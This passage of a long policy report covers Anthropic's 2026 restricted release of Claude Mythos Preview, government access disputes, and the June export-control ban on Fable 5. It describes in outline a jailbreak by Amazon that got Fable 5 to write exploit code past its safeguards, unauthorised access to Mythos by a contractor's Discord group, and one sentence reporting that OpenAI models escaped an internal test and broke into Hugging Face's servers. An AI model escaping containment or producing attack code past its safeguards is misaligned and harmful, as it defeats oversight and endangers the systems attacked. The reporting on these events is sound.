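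On 7 April, Anthropic announced the restricted release of a version called Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All of them could use the preview to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it did not plan to make the preview generally available.

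The announcement was much more specific than the leaked draft. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

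Anthropic handled these flaws by coordinated disclosure. It told the software's maintainers first and described the three examples only after the patches were out. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the written details. Readers cannot recover the details from the hash, but once a patch exists, Anthropic can publish them, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company had them in April. This let Anthropic put its claims on record without helping attackers, which mattered because 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, as Cyber Daily reported. The company also promised a public report within 90 days.

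Anthropic also had to decide who would get early access to the model. Makers of widely used software were a sensible first choice, because a patch to a browser protects everyone who installs it. But Axios noted that companies specialising in critical infrastructure security did not seem to have a strong presence among the partners. Security strategist Chris Grove pointed out that the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower are harder to patch than ordinary computers. Their operators would therefore have needed more warning than most.

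The government soon had a say in who got access. By early May, according to the Journal, administration officials had asked Anthropic to hold off on adding more companies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on 2 June after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government.

### The warning to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the chief executives of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) named the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among them. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was already a Glasswing partner. The officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and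 to prepare their defences. They had arranged the meeting at short notice, but many executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering.

Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that one bank's failure could damage the wider financial system. Warning these banks first is defensible, but it also gave them an advantage over smaller ones. According to heise online, the government asked several of them to look for vulnerabilities with Mythos. The meeting stayed private for three days, until Bloomberg reported it on 10 April. Until then, a small bank would have known about Mythos from Anthropic's announcement, but would not have known that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve considered the matter urgent.

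That same day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back a public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement instead made release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and did not mention needing officials' approval.

### Uneven access inside the government

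While the Treasury was warning banks, federal agencies were trying to find out whether they could use the model. When agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees their spending and technology, it said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts, but it could work with the rest of the government while its court case continued.

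On 17 April the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Sources told Axios that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). By the end of the month White House staff were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). Meanwhile, the administration continued to defend the label in court.

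Agencies received quite different treatment in the meantime.

| Body | Briefing | Use of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | No public account | Using it by April |
| CAISI | Anthropic briefed its parent department | Reportedly testing it in April |
| CISA | Briefed by mid-April | None until June |
| Treasury | Bessent joined the early April call | Negotiating for it in April |
| Technology chiefs of other agencies | Anthropic briefed them in early May | Many still without it in June |

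The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was using a product that its own leaders had declared a security risk. The NSA attacks foreign systems as well as defending American ones. CISA, whose job is to help banks, power plants and civilian agencies protect themselves, had received only the briefing. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had slowed its efforts to get the model.

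Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and that its acting director took part in early White House calls about the new models but had little influence. One industry source said that companies no longer knew whom at the agency to share threat information with. CISA could learn from a briefing that the danger was serious, but it could not check that for itself or scan anything.

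Others in the government heard even less. Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) described the frustration of agencies' chief information officers. "Nobody briefed us," one source said. Several officers blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which they said had blocked them from dealing with Anthropic while private companies used the model. Anthropic briefed the officers itself in early May. Another source, however, said that ONCD had lobbied for wider access in some cases and that the model was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm and fix whatever it found.

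CISA received full access in June but still had no clear instructions from ONCD on how to use it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July its staff were scanning government code and had found many vulnerabilities, two sources told Reuters in a report carried by Insurance Journal. Some of those flaws presumably existed in April, when the NSA could use Mythos and CISA could not. The delay therefore probably did some harm, though nobody has shown that an attacker exploited any of them.

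The Pentagon's position remained muddled. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the department had told contractors to remove Anthropic's products or risk losing their business, then told them within a month that they could ignore the order for now.

### How states and other countries heard

State and local bodies relied mostly on what was already public. On 28 April the California Cybersecurity Integration Center issued a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), marked for unrestricted sharing. It told public bodies to patch critical flaws faster, require more than a password at login, and separate parts of their networks so that an intruder could not move freely. Its listed sources were Anthropic's published documents, two security companies and Reuters. It misdated the release as 14 April instead of 7 April, which suggests that the centre had no direct contact with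 Anthropic.

The bulletin came three weeks after the announcement, but its advice was sound, and a county water board could follow it without access to Mythos or the details of a private briefing. California needed Anthropic only to state publicly and credibly that the danger was real, and the company had done so.

Foreign regulators moved faster. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. Two days later Reuters (2026) relayed a report that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses in critical systems. Britain also had information from UK AISI, which had tested the model. By 22 April a Bank of England industry group had declared the financial sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026).

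Others mainly watched. Australia's markets regulator said on 20 April that it was monitoring Mythos, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned that no framework existed to govern such models, according to The Next Web's *ASIC joins global regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos AI for banking system risks* (2026). Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security office, expected "upheavals" in how people deal with software flaws. Many supervisors also had little experience with AI. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, only two in ten regulators reported advanced use of AI, and financial firms were adopting it at more than twice their rate, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

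### Unauthorised access through a contractor

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Mythos without permission since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explained that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was located, using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

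Members showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected Anthropic's own. California's bulletin later reported that three people were involved and that Anthropic had revoked their access.

This was a more dangerous failure than the March leak because the contractor's access let the group use a powerful hacking model, while the leaked draft only revealed that the model existed. The access also continued for two weeks before it became public. If the group had wanted to attack someone, it could have done so while most of the affected software was still unpatched. As far as anyone has reported, the intruders did not obtain the model's weights, so Anthropic could shut them out.

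David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought the breach "was bound to happen", because the partner companies together probably gave thousands of people access. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have broken in. His point about access applies to any trusted-partner scheme. Each added organisation can patch more software, but it also brings in more employees and contractors who might misuse the model or lose their credentials.

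### The marketing objection

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. A US official, speaking to Axios, accused Anthropic of using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government" during its fight with the Pentagon.

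Anthropic had incentives to make the model sound powerful. The leaked draft was promotional material, and a company about to sell a model benefits when people believe it is too powerful for general use. The private briefings raise the same concern, because a company that needs allies in Washington has a reason to impress officials, and no rival or outside expert can challenge its claims in a closed meeting.

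In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there was not yet evidence that Mythos had significantly changed the cybersecurity risks that language models already posed. He cited early tests by outside researchers and the view of the security expert Bruce Schneier: "You don't need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found." If older models could find the same flaws, restricting Mythos would protect less than Anthropic implied.

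Evidence from outside the company, however, suggests that the danger was real. UK AISI called the model a "step up" over earlier ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The developer Willison (2026) supported the restricted release in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser and frequent critic of Anthropic, said that the cyber risk was "more on the real side", according to Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. Even a senior Pentagon official called the model a "watershed moment", MeriTalk reported in May.

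These results do not fully answer Schneier, because a count of flaws found with Mythos does not show how many an older model would have found in the same code with the same effort. Clark denied that Mythos was a "special model" and expected similar systems from other companies within months. By early May, as he had predicted, OpenAI had a cyber model with similar capabilities and, despite Altman's remarks, was limiting access to it too. So Anthropic was probably describing a real danger and profiting from the description, and officials had good reason to test the model before relying on the company's account.

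### What the leak changed

The leak brought the news forward by 12 days. Anthropic had written the draft for publication, and on 7 April it published a longer and more alarming list of findings. The public would therefore have learned in April almost everything about the model's abilities that it learned in March. Nolan did not give the publication date in the draft, and Anthropic has not said whether the leak hurried the launch, so without the leak Anthropic might have published somewhat later.

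Attackers gained little from those 12 days because the draft gave them no flaw to exploit and no access to the model. The general idea wasn't new either, since OpenAI had already rated a model released in February as highly capable in cybersecurity. Glasswing partners kept their advantage, and many had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

The leak determined the date of the March fall in cybersecurity shares, but an official announcement could easily have caused one too. On 27 March CrowdStrike fell 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%, according to ShareCompare (2026), as investors worried that AI would reduce demand for traditional security products. CrowdStrike and Tenable had fallen further in February, after Anthropic openly launched a tool that scans code for flaws. CrowdStrike lost nearly 10% and Tenable 12%, as reported in B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump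 on AI fears* (2026). With an official announcement, the March fall might have been milder for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, because investors would have learned at the same time that both companies were launch partners.

Anthropic did lose control of the framing. For 12 days the most quotable description of Mythos was the draft's warning that attackers would outpace defenders, which Axios repeated on 29 March. In the official announcement, the company balanced the danger with "reason for optimism" and gave defenders something to do. Readers in March got the warning with only an outline of the plan, and learning of it as a secret uncovered by a magazine probably made it more frightening. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, though the announcement drew far more attention to the same capability within two weeks.

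The leak also allowed security companies that were not partners, and officials who had not been briefed, to read about Mythos on 26 March and start asking questions. It is hard to tell whether many did. The responses from regulators abroad all came after 7 April, and the American technology chiefs who complained about ONCD were still uninformed in May. Early public news was of limited use to these chiefs because they wanted instructions and access to the model.

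The change in government policy is the hardest effect to attribute to the leak. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety measures, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. By May it was considering formal oversight of the most advanced models, which led to an executive order in June. The Journal's sources traced Vance's alarm to a White House briefing, not to the *Fortune* story. If Anthropic had planned that briefing before 26 March, the leak at most added some urgency. If the leak prompted the briefing, then a misconfigured blog helped bring about the government's first serious response to the model.

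## The test on classified systems and the access ban of June 2026

The March leak exposed an announcement that Anthropic intended to publish anyway. In June 2026, the public heard fragments of evidence that the government withheld. Some concerned a test of Mythos on classified computer systems, and others a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. The government cut off foreign access to the model because of this bypass.

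### What Mythos did in the test

At *AI and the American Dream* (2026), an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The four witnesses came from an industry association and three research institutes, so none of them could confirm or qualify it.

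After *The Economist* quoted the remark, it spread on social media, where some users changed it to "NSA confirms a breach". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explained that Warner had been describing an authorised test, in which government staff attacked their own networks to find weaknesses. The news site Security Affairs also altered the claim, changing Warner's "our classified systems" to "NSA classified systems" in its headline, *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said readers should not take the line literally and that he should have added caveats. He assumed the testers had combined Mythos with other tools under particular conditions.

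On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account than Warner's. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) includes both accounts.

| | Warner, 11 June | Unnamed official, 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | Broke into systems | Identified certain vulnerabilities |
| How many systems | "Almost all" classified ones | No number given |
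| How long it took | Hours | Hours to identify the flaws, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time |
| Who ran the test | Not stated in the quoted remark | Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, through Project Glasswing |

A tester who finds a flaw may need days to write an exploit that uses it to break in, or may never manage it. Agencies usually keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so a tester working inside one may find flaws that a foreign hacker could not reach.

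Warner therefore probably overstated the speed of the result, but the official did not contradict him on everything. The model may have exploited the flaws later, and "certain vulnerabilities" could mean flaws in a few systems or in hundreds. The official also had a reason to make government networks sound less exposed, and spoke anonymously, so nobody could ask follow-up questions in public.

The NSA and Anthropic, which could settle the matter, both declined to comment. They could say little publicly because officials may classify the results of such a test, and a precise correction would help an attacker. If the NSA announced that Mythos had entered only four of fifty networks, a foreign agency would learn that four were weak and that an AI model could get into them. A denial without numbers would reveal less, but the public would have little reason to believe it.

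A frightening claim therefore circulated for 12 days with a senator's and a general's names attached before an anonymous source qualified it. Warner could have avoided the problem by saying that Mythos had found flaws in highly secure systems within hours, which would have supported his case for mandatory testing almost as well.

### The order of 12 June

Two days before the hearing, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners.

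Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, tested Fable 5 and got it to give cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* also reported that officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof".

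At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

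The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers exports for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

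Officials could not have classified what Anthropic itself knew about Fable 5, but export law let them restrict access to the model. The company remained free to criticise the order and did so that evening.

### Competing reasons

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

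An administration official gave Axios the government's reason the same day, saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). David Sacks then said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. White House officials said they had pleaded with the company for hours.

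Albergotti (2026) reported another explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. His source said that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how they had learned of the suspected access or which group they meant. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

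Officials at the time gave the jailbreak as the reason for the order, and none has publicly said that the test on classified systems led to it. Some readers connected the order with Warner's remark the day before. Tom's Hardware, for example, presented the test as shedding light on the ban. The timing is suggestive, and the NSA was involved in both episodes.

### The specialists' letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and 126 when SC Media counted them, from people at companies including Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Google. The signatories argued that Anthropic's most capable models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said the jailbreak only allowed a security review of code, and that banning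 the model would deprive defenders of it while attackers used something else.

Stamos explained the technical dispute in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can develop one into a working exploit, but defenders can also use it to see what needs fixing. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help.

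The letter also had critics. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found its statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos with or without the ban. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticised signatories who had earlier described Mythos as a threat and now played down its abilities.

### How the ban ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited release. He wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, CNN's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026) reported. The permission covered organisations listed in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed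 off the market.

Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department had controlled it for 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Amazon's findings in more detail. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on 12 June had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, so outsiders had been relying on incomplete accounts from both the company and the government. Anthropic now reported that all eight other models it had tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

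Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and said that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. With the new classifier, Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards were grounds for switching off the model worldwide.

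The comparison with weaker models does not fully answer the government's concern. It shows that the answers Amazon obtained were not unusual, but someone using the same technique on a different task might have obtained more, since Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anyone judging how far Amazon's technique could go would have needed the full report and access to Fable 5, and the order had cut off nearly everyone's access to the model.

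### What outsiders could contest

Security specialists used rival models every day, so they could challenge the claim that Fable's abilities were exceptional, but they could not assess the suspicion about China because officials had not named the group or described the evidence.

Lawyers had to guess the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, correctly guessed on 15 June that Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, and thought the legal framework plausible. The published text allowed critics to make more specific objections. Harvard Law Review's essay pointed out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerned military intelligence in a few countries, while his order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also questioned whether using a model is an export at all. A Fable 5 user receives answers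 but never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could have argued that access may eventually pass on some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own system on the replies, which is called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

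Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which tests supported the order, whether Commerce had applied the same standard to other models, when officials had first contacted Anthropic and what would persuade those officials to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

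Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, answered some questions about the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that the order had not gone through interagency review, and that Kessler said the law did not require it. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and, when asked about that analysis, pointed to CAISI's role in assessing models. His answers still did not show whether CAISI had evaluated Amazon's jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter.

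The government's case for withholding evidence is strongest for the suspected Chinese access, because publishing the details could have exposed an intelligence source and helped the group avoid detection. Officials also had reason not to publish Amazon's prompts, since people could have tried them on other models and on Fable 5 when it returned.

Neither reason required secrecy about the legal basis, the standard for lifting the order or the date of the first warning to Anthropic. Nor did either justify keeping the evidence from Congress, whose members had offered to meet in private. Officials could probably have told some people at Anthropic about the suspected access, because the company was already working with intelligence agencies on classified systems. If the suspicion was right, Anthropic was well placed to search its own records for the intruders.

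Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with officials in the weeks before launch, and officials shut the model down three days after release. Kessler drew the opposite lesson, telling the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily. As the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

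## The unpublished United States framework for testing AI models

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release. Officials wrote the detailed rules over the next two months, presented them to a group of companies and decided not to publish them. A nonprofit sued for the text, and on 30 October the White House refused to release any of it.

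### CAISI's agreements with developers

The government had already been testing models without such rules. CAISI, which began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Those agreements continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI would test their models in classified environments before release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

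The tests focused on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. In a classified environment, testers can use secret government information about real weapons and networks. The department did not publish the terms of the agreements or explain what it would do if a model's results were alarming.

CAISI published some of its findings, but the public sometimes learned its verdict only from the company whose model it had tested. In June, for example, Anthropic announced that CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Companies have much more reason to publicize favorable verdicts than unfavorable ones.

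### Section 3 of the order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave officials 60 days from 2 June to build a more formal framework for testing AI models. Section 3 put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify under it.

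The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA but does not need their agreement. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The NSA therefore helps write the test and sets the threshold for passing it. It is a sensible choice to help write the test, because few other bodies know as much about what skilled attackers can do. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers, and may want to use a model in its own operations while deciding how dangerous that model is. The order provides no independent body to check the threshold, and outsiders cannot check it because it is secret.

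The officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them and does not specify how long they should have the model before the public gets it.

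Under an earlier draft, which Axios described on 20 May, developers would have shared their models at least 90 days before public release. The signed order instead set a maximum of 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government would have received it by 3 August under the draft. Under the order, the government would get access on 1 September at the earliest, and the developer could take part by handing the model over on 30 September.

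The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework. Such terms mainly protect the developer by limiting what officials may do with its model and whom they may tell. Depending on the wording, they could also prevent officials from publishing a test result the developer disliked.

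Nothing in section 3 authorises the government to require a licence, clearance or permit before a company develops or releases a model. Officials could still use other laws, and on 12 June they used export controls to demand a licence for Fable 5. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), and the June demand had shown developers what could happen to a company that was out of favour.

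### The pause in CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's account. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

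The Journal relied on unnamed sources. It linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

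Concern about misuse is a good reason to edit reports but a weaker reason to stop publishing them. CAISI could have reported a model's overall performance and left out the prompts and individual tasks, much as MLCommons limited what it published about each system.

### The meeting of 4 August

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported the next day that these companies and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the finished text.

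White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported the same day that only participating companies would receive the details. Those companies did not get a copy to keep, and Axios later reported that the White House had not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially relying on memory.

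The public knows about the text only through people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

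During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The company's own employees would have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that this could address a gap in many earlier proposals, which overlooked the risks of companies using unreleased models internally. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

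That request makes the tests more accurate, because a half-trained model may behave differently from the finished one. But it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find. A company that has already announced a launch date will be reluctant to rebuild its safeguards on day 28.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly does not restrict them after release. This omission is odd for security, because a developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, so review before release matters more for open models. The administration was considering whether to include them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

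The final text also lacked any process for companies to report publicly when an advanced model causes harm before its release. One such incident had already happened in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Reasons and objections

The Daily Signal reported that the document was kept secret for national security reasons and because it was still evolving. The security argument could justify withholding some passages, depending on what they contain. The second argument is weak. Agencies often publish drafts and interim rules because they expect to change them, and outside comments might have helped with the missing definitions.

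Semafor reported that officials had told companies the administration would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

Companies outside the meeting could not sensibly volunteer for rules they had not read. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source laboratories also worried about losing customers to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Open-weight companies did not know whether they could submit a model at all. But Nolan noted that exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

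Other critics also objected to the secrecy, though they disagreed about how strictly the government should regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher rules, wrote: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

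The most detailed objection came from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepted that officials should withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he argued that a government evaluation is useful largely because it gives the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that nobody can rely on that opinion without knowing who gave it and what they examined. Without this information, people may suspect favouritism when officials approve a model, or a grudge when they block one, as they did with Fable 5.

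Londoño's argument applies less well when the purpose of testing is to get vulnerabilities fixed before a model is released. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a common server, and the server's maker issues a patch before the model goes on sale. People are safer even if they never hear about the test, although secret testing cannot give them much reason to feel protected.

### The lawsuit

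On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Commerce bureau that had issued the June order. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the complete text of the framework, the identities of those taking part and the legal authority the government was relying on.

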